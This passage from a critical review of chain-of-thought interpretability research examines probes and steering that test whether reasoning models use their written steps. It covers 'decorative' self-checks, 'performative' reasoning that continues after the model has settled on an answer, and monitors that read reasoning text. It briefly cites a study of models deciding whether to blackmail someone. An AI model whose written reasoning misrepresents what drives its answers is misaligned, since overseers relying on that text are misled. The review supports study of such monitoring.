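| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

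The gradient method gave a smaller core in nine of ten comparisons, by 1.7 to 4 percentage points, which is one or two steps in a prefix of 62. The paper describes it as consistently the best, but deleting in random order gave a smaller core for Olmo-3 on HARP. These margins do not suggest that gradients contain much information about which steps the model needs. The gradient method is also much faster, because it doesn't have to try every step.

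Gemini did worse than random order in all ten comparisons, though even a useless ranking should do about as well as a random one. All three methods keep trying to delete steps until no single step can be removed, so a ranking affects only which core remains. Gemini presumably ranks connecting remarks lowest and derivations highest, as a careful reader would. Deleting many connecting remarks makes the rest of the text less natural, which may use up the allowance for attainability early. The process would then have to stop at a core full of calculations that the model could have redone without writing them out. This explanation is only a guess, but the result does show that a sensible account of an argument's logic can be a poor guide to what a particular model needs in order to answer.

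### The probe and its accuracy

The probe uses the labels from the gradient method. The researchers run the model over the problem and the prefix, collect the activations at the tokens of one step, and average them over the tokens. This leaves one vector per layer, and they join these vectors end to end. For the 30-layer model used as an example earlier, a 20-token sentence goes from 2.4 million numbers to 120,000. A small two-layer network turns this long vector *h* into a score:

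score = *w*₂ · max(0, *W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂.

The probe computes 128 weighted sums of the activations, sets the negative ones to zero and adds up the rest with a second set of weights. The researchers trained it on 80% of the labelled steps and tested it on the other 20%, with equal numbers of important and removable steps, so guessing would score 50%. They also trained the same kind of probe on activations recorded while the model processed the step alone, without the problem or earlier text. The table gives the percentage of steps that each probe classified correctly.

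| Model | HARP: with earlier text | HARP: step alone | MATH-500: with earlier text | MATH-500: step alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.0 | 68.9 | 83.8 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 80.6 | 56.7 | 80.5 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 82.5 | 57.3 | 83.5 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 82.5 | 72.7 | 80.5 | 61.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 81.6 | 70.5 | 82.8 | 72.3 |

With the earlier text, all ten scores fall between 80% and 84%, which is well above chance and very uniform for models that differ so much in size and origin. Replacing the flexible probe with a linear one on the same input lowered scores by only 2 to 5 points on HARP, so a simple weighted sum can recover most of the signal. Small transformer networks that took in every token separately did worse than the simple probe on the averages.

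The reported scores are probably a little too high. The researchers report the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, which can be higher partly by chance. They also describe splitting the data into training and test sets by step, not by problem. If so, steps from the same chain can end up in both sets, and the probe may learn facts about a particular problem, such as that the steps which handle one of its equations tend to be important. A control with randomly assigned labels gave 50%, but it can't detect this kind of leak, because random labels follow no pattern within a chain. Testing the probe only on problems left out of training would show whether the leak affects the scores.

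The comparison with isolated steps shows that the signal depends partly on the text before the step. Removing that text lowered performance by 8 to 25 points, a wider range than the 10 to 20 given in the paper's main text. An estimate of importance would produce such a drop, since "13/9 = 52/36" may be vital in one solution and pointless in another. But several more mundane explanations would also predict it. For instance, the earlier text contains information about how far along the solution is and whether a result has already appeared.

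The paper includes a random sample of GPT-OSS's steps with their labels and the probe's predictions. The probe correctly marked "Let's analyze region." and the fraction above as removable, and "555 < 625, so highest power is 5^3 = 125" and "So remainder 3." as important. Among its errors, it marked a completed sum, 26\*27/2 = 351, as important although the model could do without it, and it marked the unfinished "sqrt(3481) =?" as removable although it was important. The sample supports the researchers' claim that sentences of the same type can have different labels, but most readers would have classified many of its lines correctly from the words alone.

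### Whether a reader of the text could do as well

The researchers therefore trained classifiers on the text of each step. One used TF-IDF, which represents a sentence by the frequencies of its words and short phrases and gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere. Another used sentence embeddings, vectors that lie close together when sentences have similar meanings. The researchers also fine-tuned ModernBERT, a language model that reads text but does not generate it, to predict the labels with and without the rest of the chain. All the classifiers did moderately well, but none matched the activation probe. ModernBERT did better with the earlier text than without it.

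Finally, Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 1,500 steps for each model and dataset as removable or not. It scored 60% or less, even though it had one advantage over the probe. Gemini saw the whole chain and could check whether any later sentence used a step's result, while the probe's input stops at that step.

In other respects the comparison is less fair. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled steps, while Gemini got no examples. Gemini was also told that a sentence is removable if "all subsequent sentences remain logically supported" without it. The labels instead depend on whether one particular model can still produce the answer when the sentence and most of those after it are removed. A calculation that the model can do without writing it out is essential under Gemini's definition but may be labelled removable. Some of Gemini's errors could therefore be correct under the definition it was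 given.

A language model's failure to find something in a text is weak evidence that the text lacks it. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, compared language models, probes and word-frequency classifiers on nine prediction tasks about chains of thought. One task was to predict from a partial chain whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The right answer was yes in half of the cases. GPT-5.2 predicted yes in 97% of cases when given only a description of the task, and in all of them when also given a few labelled examples. The word-frequency classifier did far better with the same text, so the words contained clues that GPT-5.2 missed. Probes or word-frequency classifiers beat the language models on six of the nine tasks, although no method was best on all of them.

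The fine-tuned ModernBERT is the most informative text baseline because it learned from the same labels as the probe. But it is far smaller than most of the reasoning models and less capable at mathematics. Its lower score may mean only that a model has to be able to follow a competition problem to judge a step in it. The obvious next experiment is to fine-tune a language model of the same size as the one that wrote the chain. But that model would compute its own activations from the text, much like those the probe uses, so it would be hard to distinguish information in the text from information in the activations. Nikankin and colleagues already have a similar result, in which probes on one model's activations could predict the labels of chains that another model had written.

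### Why the signal comes before the steps that depend on it

Nikankin and colleagues call the signal "pre-hoc", meaning that it exists before the model has written the steps that use the current one. They extracted each step's activations after running the model over the whole prefix, but causal attention prevented later text from affecting those activations. The activations are enough to tell an important step from a removable one four times out of five.

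This doesn't have to involve much prediction. In the pencil problem, anyone who has read the question and the plan can tell that "12 × 15 = 180" will be needed, because the next operation is obvious. Whether a step can be removed can also depend mainly on what came before it. If an earlier sentence has already stated a result, a sentence that repeats it can probably be removed whatever comes next, and the model's activations at that sentence can reflect the repetition directly. To show that a model forecasts the use of a step, researchers would need the same opening text to lead to some continuations that use the step and some that don't. The activations at the step are identical across these continuations, so a probe could at best predict how often the step gets used. None of the labels here measure that frequency, because each comes from a single chain.

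To locate the importance signal, the researchers trained separate probes on each layer and on the first, middle and last token of each step. The layers all gave similar accuracy, and no single layer or position equalled the full probe. The researchers conclude that the signal is distributed across the network and that combining layers is necessary for the most ambiguous steps.

Combining layers adds little, however. A probe on the second-to-last layer alone scored between 77% and 83%, at most 6 points below the full probe and in some cases within 1. Since each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, information from an early layer normally remains available in all later ones. A signal that one layer produces and the rest pass along would therefore look distributed in this test. The similar accuracy across layers also counts slightly against the idea of an estimate. If the model had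 to work out how useful a step would be, accuracy should rise in later layers. Similar accuracy throughout fits better with features that are available early on.

### Probes for a different measure of importance

All of this evidence relies on one way of labelling steps. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), instead uses importance under resampling, the measure Bogdan and colleagues used to find thought anchors. The paper reports that lightweight probes on a model's activations can identify the important sentences with "reliable accuracy", using many orders of magnitude less compute than resampling. Resampling labels don't depend on gradients, forced answers or a search for a minimal set, so the probes' success would make it harder to dismiss the findings of Nikankin and colleagues as a product of their pruning.

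Measurement artefacts can also be decoded from activations, so the paper is wrong to conclude from the decodability of importance that resampling scores probably reflect real properties of the model's computation. For example, the corruption test described earlier gives high scores to lines that state the answer, largely because small models copy them. A probe could learn to spot such lines almost perfectly, and the scores would still be little help in understanding the reasoning.

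What counts as reliable prediction depends on how rare the important sentences are. Du and colleagues found that fewer than one step in 40 was consequential by their version of resampling, whereas a typical core contains a fifth to a quarter of the prefix. When 2% of steps matter, a classifier that labels every step unimportant is 98% accurate. They therefore scored their methods by the area under the precision–recall curve, where a perfect ranking of the steps gets 1 and a random one gets about 0.02. Because the labels are noisy estimates, they also calculated a ceiling of around 0.6, the score that a second set of estimates from another batch of continuations would get.

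Du and colleagues tested whether the text of a chain reveals which steps are consequential. Language models without special training did poorly. The best, with 27 billion parameters, scored about a ninth of the ceiling on the main test problems. The researchers then fine-tuned models as critics to predict the chance of success at each step. The critics scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half of the ceiling, on chains that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on chains that ended in a right answer. The researchers suspect that the wrong chains are easier partly because the decisive step is often the line in which the model states an answer that its working did not support.

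Du and colleagues present this as a finding about text, but it is also relevant to activations. Their smallest critic started from Qwen3-1.7B, the same model that wrote the chains. The critic read each chain under a different prompt, and training changed its weights, but it started with nearly the same internal computations that a probe of the original model would have had access to. If those computations produced an easily readable estimate of how much a step raises the chance of the right answer, the critic should have learned to use it. Instead, it did about as badly as the critic with 27 billion parameters. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the chains in its ordinary mode, without extended reasoning, but Du and colleagues saw the same gap between right and wrong answers when it reasoned at length.

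The two results could both be true. A step that the model was almost certain to write scores near zero under resampling, even though the model may be unable to answer when that step is pruned. A model might well have a readable signal for whether a result is needed but none for whether a step was a lucky choice. The ICML paper's probe results are harder to reconcile with the critics' weak performance, since both the probes and the critics predict resampling scores. The methods differ in that Du and colleagues counted only lasting shifts of more than 10 percentage points and scored chains with right and wrong answers separately. A probe that does well on both kinds of chain together may owe much of its success to the chains with wrong answers.

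### The view at full strength, and two searches that found nothing

On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues boldly claim that reasoning models "internally 'know' which of their own reasoning steps are important". On this view, as a model writes each step, it estimates the role that step will play in reaching the answer, based on the problem and everything written so far. The estimate is present throughout the layers and exists before the later steps do, but the words do not express it. The abstract on the ICML page adds that the representation "generalizes across models", whereas the revised version claims only that probes on different models identify largely the same steps as important.

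Training might plausibly produce such a signal because it would make important earlier results easier to retrieve. When a model needs an earlier result, its attention heads have to locate it among hundreds of sentences, and they can do so only by matching something in the activations at those positions. The receiver heads that Bogdan and colleagues identified concentrate on a small number of sentences, so something about those sentences must set them apart. Models that marked the results likely to be needed again would solve more problems, so training would reinforce the marking.

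If the probe had found such a mark, we might learn something from its weights. Nikankin and colleagues applied the logit lens to the weights of their linear probe at each layer. This method treats a direction in the activations as the model's final vector and lists the tokens it makes most and least likely. For a direction that represents a nameable concept, the list often contains related words. Here it contained fragments such as "circul", "\_UPLOAD" and "konst" at layer 11, and the results were equally meaningless for all models and datasets. The closest thing to a pattern in the printed examples is at layer 23, where six of the ten most likely tokens are three-digit numbers. That could be chance, or the probe may respond to arithmetic.

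This is at most weak evidence against an internal estimate, because importance need not line up with any particular word and the logit lens is often uninformative in early layers. A probe's weights can also be misleading, because they include corrections for whatever else varies with the label. Still, the case for an estimate rests on the probe's accuracy, since nobody has examined the signal itself and recognised it as importance.

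The researchers also tried to sort the core steps by function, because steps that a model singles out might share one, such as setting up an equation or ruling out a case. They got no clear result. Their single-step edits could not separate steps with different roles either, because a step that strongly disturbed the activations of later steps under one kind of edit usually did so under the others.

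## The case that an internal direction governs whether a step is used

Nikankin and colleagues trained probes that read a model's activations without changing them, so their results cannot show that the model uses the information the probes detect. Zhao and colleagues changed the activations in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (October 2025, revised 2026). They scored steps by their effect on the answer, then calculated the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. Adding that difference at a step the model had been ignoring often changed the answer. In a plain-language summary of the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues describe thinking as a "steerable latent variable", meaning an internal signal that controls whether the model uses what it has written.

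### The True-Thinking Score

To score a step *s*, the researchers cut the chain just after it, append "The final result is" and record the probability of *y*, the answer that the model gives after its full chain. They do the same with *s*′, a copy of the step in which they have moved the numbers up or down by 1, 2 or 3. If they leave the earlier steps *C* intact, the difference is the step's necessity:

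necessity = *P*(*y* | *C*, *s*) − *P*(*y* | *C*, *s*′).

On its own, this comparison has the redundancy problem. One of the paper's examples asks for the distance between two centres of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. If a chain finds the distance with a formula of Euler's and then confirms it with coordinates, an error in the second calculation may change nothing, because the first still supplies the answer. So the researchers make a second comparison, in which they also change the numbers in all the earlier steps. With *C*′ for this corrupted context,

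sufficiency = *P*(*y* | *C*′, *s*) − *P*(*y* | *C*′, *s*′).

The True-Thinking Score averages the sizes of the two effects:

TTS(*s*) = ½ ( |necessity| + |sufficiency| ).

It ignores their signs, so a step that pushes the model away from its answer also counts as used.

Suppose that the coordinate check ends in a line that states the distance, and consider some invented probabilities. With the context intact, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 when the line is correct and 0.94 when its numbers are wrong. With the context corrupted, these probabilities fall to 0.60 and 0.10. The line's necessity is 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01, so a test that altered only this line would make it seem unimportant. Its sufficiency is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, and its score is ½ (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255, which is high compared with scores in real chains.

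The second comparison improves on tests that alter one step at a time. But both comparisons use forced answering, so an early step can score near zero because the model cannot answer yet, even if later steps depend heavily on it.

### How many steps are decorative

The paper classifies steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative. In the current version, these make up nearly 60% of steps for Qwen3.6-35B, over 30% for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

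High scores are rare. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the average score is about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps score above 0.3, and 2.3% score above 0.7. The steps above 0.3 contribute at least 0.028 to the average, so the other 93.6% contribute almost nothing. High and low scores alternate within a chain, but later steps score higher on average, which is expected because early steps can hardly pass the test.

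Thinking Machines' *True-Thinking Score (TTS)*, a worked example in the AI company's documentation, repeats the measurement on 50 MATH-500 problems with three other models. The share of decorative steps is 59% for Qwen3.5-4B, 55% for Qwen3.6-27B and 35% for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. Thinking Machines concludes that larger models write fewer decorative steps. Three models are weak evidence for this, especially since the largest also wrote much shorter chains (11 steps on average, against 27 and 32 for the other two). Zhao and colleagues' figures do not show this trend, since Kimi-K2.6 is about eight times the size of the Nemotron model and has a slightly higher share of decorative steps.

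The replication also departs from the original in a way that probably inflates its figures. Thinking Machines measured the probability of the correct answer, not of the answer the model gave. When a model gets a problem wrong, as the three models did on 30% to 42% of the problems, the correct answer may have almost no probability at any point, in which case every step scores near zero. The documentation reports this pattern and attributes it to the model never finding a workable path. But the measurement would produce the same pattern even if the model relied heavily on every step of its wrong solution.

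Zhao and colleagues found that about 12% of self-checking steps, the "aha moments" of their title, scored below 0.005 for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 21% for Nemotron-1.5B. In one chain, the model finds that the side of an octagon is 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute", works out the same expression to more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every step of this check scored below 0.005. In the example described earlier, changing the line beginning "Check:" that confirms cot *x* moved the model's confidence by less than a hundred-billionth in either context.

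A self-check often takes several sentences, and scoring them one at a time might hide their combined effect, because the corrupted context for the last sentence includes the earlier sentences of the same check. The researchers partly address this by testing whole low-scoring checks. When they changed the numbers before such a check and left the check itself unchanged, they could always push the model from a right answer to a wrong one, even though the check could still contain enough information to reach the right answer.

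The replication suggests that self-checks are not decorative more often than other steps. Its shares for self-checks are 57%, 55% and 36%, almost the same as for all steps. They are much higher than the original 12% and 21%, which Thinking Machines attributes to splitting chains at words such as "Wait". Such splitting produces fragments like "Wait, let me re-check." that do nothing without the calculation after them.

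The researchers also used the scores to prune chains and, through self-training, to get models to write shorter ones. The abstract gives the reduction as 66%, but in the results table the chains on MATH problems fall from 732 tokens to 488, a cut of one third. The 66% may be the share that was left, since 488 is about 66.7% of 732. Shorter chains after training are useful in practice, but they are weak evidence about the original chains, because a model may learn to write more tersely whether or not the sentences it drops had an effect.

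### What changing the numbers leaves out

In the pencil problem, the corrupted version of "180 − 47 = 133" might read "182 − 46 = 130". Each number is changed at random, separately from the others, so the equation no longer holds. If a model gives little weight to a line of false arithmetic, that line will get a low score, but the score is weak evidence of how the model treated the original, true line.

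Many steps, such as plans and doubts, contain no numbers. The researchers measure these steps by deleting them, but measure calculations by corrupting their numbers. When they corrupt the context, they leave the question unchanged and alter only numbers, so a plan written in words stays intact. The sufficiency test therefore measures what a step adds to a text with wrong arithmetic, a sound plan and the correct starting figures.

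*Thought Branches* (2025) provides independent evidence that edits of this kind can understate a step's influence. It compared several ways of replacing sentences in chains where a model decides whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand or took from elsewhere had effects close to zero, partly because the model ignored or soon overrode them. Replacements that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues make the model answer at once, so it cannot override an error in writing, but it can still discount the error.

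Another version of the test avoids arithmetic by using CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, with steps rewritten by GPT-5. One question is where to find magazines alongside many other printed works. The original step is "bookstores are designed to sell both books and periodicals", and the rewrite replaces bookstores with train stations. Most scores were again low and a few were high, so the long tail does not come only from changing numbers. In this example, though, the original step contains the correct answer and the rewrite contains a wrong option, so a model could follow either version by copying.

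### Steering a step into use and out of it

The researchers extracted a direction from problems in the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). At a given layer, they took the activations at the last token of each step and subtracted one average from another:

*v* = mean *h*(steps scoring at least 0.9) − mean *h*(steps scoring 0).

They call *v* the TrueThinking direction. To steer a step, they either add *v* to or subtract it from the activations of all the step's tokens at a single layer.

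The engagement test uses cases where the model answers correctly from the earlier steps and still does so after a step with corrupted numbers, which it seems to ignore. The researchers add *v* to the corrupted step and count how often the answer becomes wrong. The disengagement test uses cases where the corrupted step has misled the model. The researchers subtract *v* and count how often the right answer comes back.

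They compared the direction with two controls. One is a random vector of the same length. The other changes the model's attention to the step at one layer, multiplying it by 100 to make the model use the step or by zero to make the model ignore it. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped at each method's best layer. "Qwen" and "Llama" refer to the DeepSeek models based on them, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters respectively.

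| Model and problems | Engagement: attention | Engagement: random | Engagement: TrueThinking | Disengagement: attention | Disengagement: random | Disengagement: TrueThinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, AMC | 6.2 | 4.0 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 26.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 10.0 | 2.0 | 49.8 | 23.9 | 30.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen, AIME | 9.3 | 1.5 | 55.5 | 25.0 | 21.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama, AMC | 24.8 | 3.5 | 17.6 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 35.3 |
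| Llama, MATH | 7.5 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 35.4 | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| Llama, AIME | 6.3 | 2.5 | 38.0 | 35.2 | 29.4 | 47.1 |
| Nemotron, AMC | 5.1 | 4.5 | 35.7 | 27.2 | 45.5 | 54.5 |
| Nemotron, MATH | 21.7 | 21.5 | 59.5 | 42.7 | 44.6 | 56.3 |
| Nemotron, AIME | 12.0 | 6.5 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 76.5 | 91.2 |

The engagement results for Qwen are the best evidence in the paper. The direction flips about half of the answers, while a random vector flips almost none, and a direction derived from AMC problems works just as well on MATH and AIME. The effect is much weaker for Llama. On the AMC problems used to derive the direction, it flips fewer answers than attention scaling does.

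The disengagement results are less impressive. The paper describes the effects as far stronger than those of random vectors. That is fair for Qwen, where the gaps are 29 to 39 percentage points, but the gaps for the other two models are 6 to 18 points. For Nemotron on AIME, disengagement restored 91.2% of answers, while a random vector restored 76.5%. The high control rates make sense because the model could already answer correctly before it read the corrupted step. Deleting the step would restore every answer, so anything that makes the step hard to read should restore many of them.

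The disengagement tests also seem to be small. For Llama on MATH, all three rates in the table correspond to whole numbers of cases if the total was 48. The direction would then have succeeded in 26 cases and the random vector in 23.

Picking the best layer for each method makes small tests harder to interpret, because the highest of about 30 noisy rates will tend to exceed the rate at a layer fixed in advance. The controls get the same advantage, which may be part of why they do so well, so the gaps between the methods and the controls are more trustworthy than the rates. This is less of a concern for the Qwen results, because layers 15 to 22 gave the strongest effects on all three sets of problems. Fixing one of those layers in advance would probably have given similar results.

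The random vector is also a weak control if the researchers drew only one. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a steering study on a different topic, found that its single random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 7 to 8 percentage points at high strengths. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors of matched length, so it could show that its main results hardly varied among them. Using only one random vector matters a good deal where the gap is 6 points, but little where it is 50.

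Zhao and colleagues report two further comparisons that favour their score. A direction from an older measure, the change in confidence when a step is added, flipped at most 11% of answers in the engagement test. The effect of their direction on Nemotron grew roughly in proportion to the scores of the steps used to build it, and steps scoring below 0.03 gave a direction with almost no effect. They interpret this as a sign that the score tracks something the model represents internally.

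Vector length may explain part of both results. The researchers add *v* at its natural length, and *v* is longer when the two groups of steps differ more. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found this problem with steering vectors built from right and wrong answers. Vectors from more widely separated groups had stronger effects, but much of the advantage disappeared once all the vectors had the same length. Repeating the comparisons with vectors of equal length would show whether length matters here too.

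### Attention and ignored self-checks

Adding *v* raised the model's attention to the steered tokens by 193% on average, and subtracting it lowered attention by 32%. Yet scaling attention directly had little effect in most of the engagement tests. The researchers suggest that whether the model engages with a step is determined first and its attention changes only afterward, so changing attention directly does not make the model engage.

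A simpler explanation is that steering may outperform attention scaling because it is the more extensive intervention, even if nothing in the model determines beforehand whether a step is used. Scaling attention at one layer changes what the model reads at that layer, whereas adding a vector there changes the activations that every later layer reads. Scaling attention across the same range of later layers would be a fairer comparison.

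The experiment on self-checks deserves more weight than the two flip tests because it is harder to pass by accident. The researchers corrupted the earlier steps and selected cases where the self-check was still correct but the model followed the corrupted steps to a wrong answer. Adding *v* to the self-check's tokens restored the right answer in about 51% of these cases at the best layer. Damaging a network rarely makes it produce a particular correct number, so the direction must have made the check's contents more influential.

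The paper goes further and describes the steered model as truly verifying its solution, but the model may just be copying the result stated in the self-check in place of the corrupted one. Self-checks usually end by stating a result, as the octagon example does with "4.14 inches". Detecting verification would require self-checks that contain the information needed to derive the right answer but not the answer itself.

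### A control need not be an estimate

A direction can change whether a model uses a step without being the model's estimate of how important the step is. For example, adding a vector to the activations might make a step more influential by making it easier for attention heads to find, or by making it resemble a final result. To show that the direction governs use in ordinary runs, researchers would have to find that unsteered steps further along it have more effect on the answer, and that removing this component from the activations makes the model less selective. Zhao and colleagues mention comparing the direction with a model's hidden states as future work, for use in a monitor.

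The criteria for choosing the steps suggest what the direction might contain. Neither part of the score can exceed 1, so a step averaging at least 0.9 must score at least 0.8 on both. Changing its numbers must therefore move the model's confidence by at least 80 percentage points, both when everything before it is correct and when every earlier number is wrong. Few intermediate calculations could do that, but a line stating the final answer could, particularly in models of this size, which Garcia found often copy the last answer in the text. The steps that score exactly zero probably include many from early in the chain, where the model cannot answer yet.

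If so, much of *v* may be the difference between a line that announces a result and one that does not. Adding *v* to a corrupted step would make the model treat the number in that step as the answer, so its final answer would flip. This fits the engagement results and the recovered self-checks. It would also explain why the direction carries over to other problems, since chains announce answers similarly across problems. This explanation is still a conjecture, but it could be tested directly by dropping every step that contains the answer before computing *v*.

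Nikankin and colleagues did remove such steps before training their probes. Their signal may therefore have little in common with the TrueThinking direction, even though both papers describe their findings in terms of steps that matter. Other groups also need to confirm the direction. Thinking Machines could not attempt the steering because its software does not expose activations, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a failed steering experiment, which the section on task difficulty covers.

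### Moving states out of the chain

Activation patching is another way to intervene on a chain of thought. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave GSM8K word problems to two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using one prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and another that asked for only the answer. They took the activations at one token of the reasoning, at one layer, substituted them for those at the last token of the answer-only prompt, and let the model continue.

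For more than 99% of the questions, at least one such transplant led to the right answer, even for questions that the original chain got wrong. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tried every token of the chain at about half of the layers, which comes to well over 2,000 attempts on a typical question. In a more informative control on Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced about 65,000 successful transplants with random vectors of the same length. Only 20.7% still worked, so most of the effect depends on what the activations contain.

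Many states transplanted from early in a chain seem to work by starting a new chain of thought rather than by supplying a solution. Transplants from the first quarter of a chain succeeded more often than those from the last quarter (34% against 22% for Llama), although the model had written less of its reasoning by that point. They were also more than twice as likely to make the model write out full reasoning despite being told not to, and this reasoning reached the right answer about two thirds of the time.

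In November 2026, two of the researchers, Mehrafarin and Konstas, used these outcomes as labels for a probe in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They used the same two models on 25 tasks, including GSM8K and 23 sets of reasoning puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. They call a state "recovering" if transplanting it produces the right answer and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of the states in Llama's chains and 28% of those in Qwen's were recovering.

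A linear probe on single states distinguished recovering states from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Every test used questions that the probe had not seen, which rules out the leak that may have raised the scores of the removability probes. Early states recover more often, so a probe could beat guessing by detecting position alone. In a control that shuffled the labels among states at the same position, probes reached only 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen.

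Next they built a direction for each question by averaging its recovering states and subtracting half the average of its failed ones. Before the model wrote anything, they rotated the last state of the answer-only prompt to point along this direction. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% with full reasoning, and Qwen's rose from 52% to 86%, compared with 77%. The steered runs needed about 19 tokens, a tenth of what full reasoning takes. Rotating the state towards the average of the failed states instead cut accuracy to 9% for Llama and 16% for Qwen.

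The researchers acknowledge that these gains are not available in practice. They needed the right answer to label the states, and they applied each direction to the same question it came from. On a yes-or-no question, the recovering states are those that produced the correct word, so their average may do little more than favour that word. Qwen's results on a causal judgement task suggest this. The probe scored 0.52 there, barely better than chance, yet the directions raised accuracy from 56% to 86%.

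Averaging the directions over all questions in a task left accuracy at 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, no better than the plain prompt, even though the researchers tested the average on the same questions used to compute it. Probes trained on one task and tested on another, however, beat chance in 587 of 600 pairings for each model. So recovering and failed states differ in a way that is shared across tasks and that a probe can detect, but averaging over questions does not turn this difference into a direction that helps the model answer.

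The result does not contradict Zhao and colleagues, who steer a model that already has the text in its context. A transplant has to supply whatever the missing chain would have supplied, which differs from question to question. A transplant also labels states by what they can do in another run, so a token may carry enough to produce the right answer there even if removing the whole sentence around it from the original chain would have no effect.

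## The case that models track how settled the answer is

A state from the middle of a chain can lead to the right answer in another run if it contains all or part of that answer, even if it contains no rating of the step it came from. The importance probes may have a similarly simple explanation. As a model writes, its activations may reflect how close it is to a fixed answer, and a probe could use that to predict which steps matter. In the pencil problem, the model has its answer once it has written "180 − 47 = 133". The check that follows is unlikely to change that answer, so a probe that detected a settled answer would correctly mark the check as removable, even if the model never rated any step.

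There is good evidence that activations carry information about how settled the answer is. It is much less clear whether this information also explains the importance probes' results.

### Probes for right and wrong answers

A long reasoning chain often states several answers before the last one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether activations distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. They split chains at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", merged the pieces so that each chunk contained an intermediate answer, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash check it against the correct answer. They then trained a small probe on the last layer's activations at the final token of each chunk.

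For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on a set of multiple-choice logic questions. The probes were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers they rated 80% likely to be right were right. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 10 percentage points or less for most models and datasets, but reached 14 in one case. A probe trained on GSM8K worked nearly as well on MATH, but on the logic questions its AUROC fell to 0.56, close to guessing.

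Some of the signal appeared before the answer. A probe predicted whether the coming answer would be right with about 65% accuracy using activations from a tenth of the way into a chunk, and with 79% accuracy using activations from the end. These percentages are hard to interpret because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so a probe that always predicted success would be about 77% accurate. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence because it does not depend on how common right answers are.

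Even so, part of the signal may reflect the problem's difficulty rather than progress toward a solution. Models answer easy problems correctly more often, so a probe that detected only difficulty would beat chance from the start of every chunk. Comparing right and wrong answers within the same chain would rule out this explanation.

The researchers also used the probe to stop the model early. On MATH, they ended the chain at the first intermediate answer that the probe rated more than 85% likely to be correct. This used 24% fewer tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy, against 88.6% for full chains. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave 82.5% accuracy, while the probe reached 87.4% with the same number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information efficiently. The result means that a probe can find a point after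 which the remaining steps are usually unnecessary, without assessing those steps.

### Comparing activations with the text

A model can also settle firmly on a wrong answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer, whether or not it was correct. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Every question has four options, so the probes only had to predict a letter.

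At each point in a chain, the researchers compared three predictions of the final answer. The first came from an attention probe that used the activations up to that point, and the second came from forced answering. For the third, a monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) read the text so far and named the answer the model seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A".

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy for R1 and improved together. The researchers call reasoning performative if the model keeps writing as though it were still working towards an answer when its activations already show strong confidence in one. In one example, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90% before R1 had written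 anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

To put a number on this, the researchers divide each chain into bins of 5%, fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and compare the slopes:

performativity rate = average of | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |.

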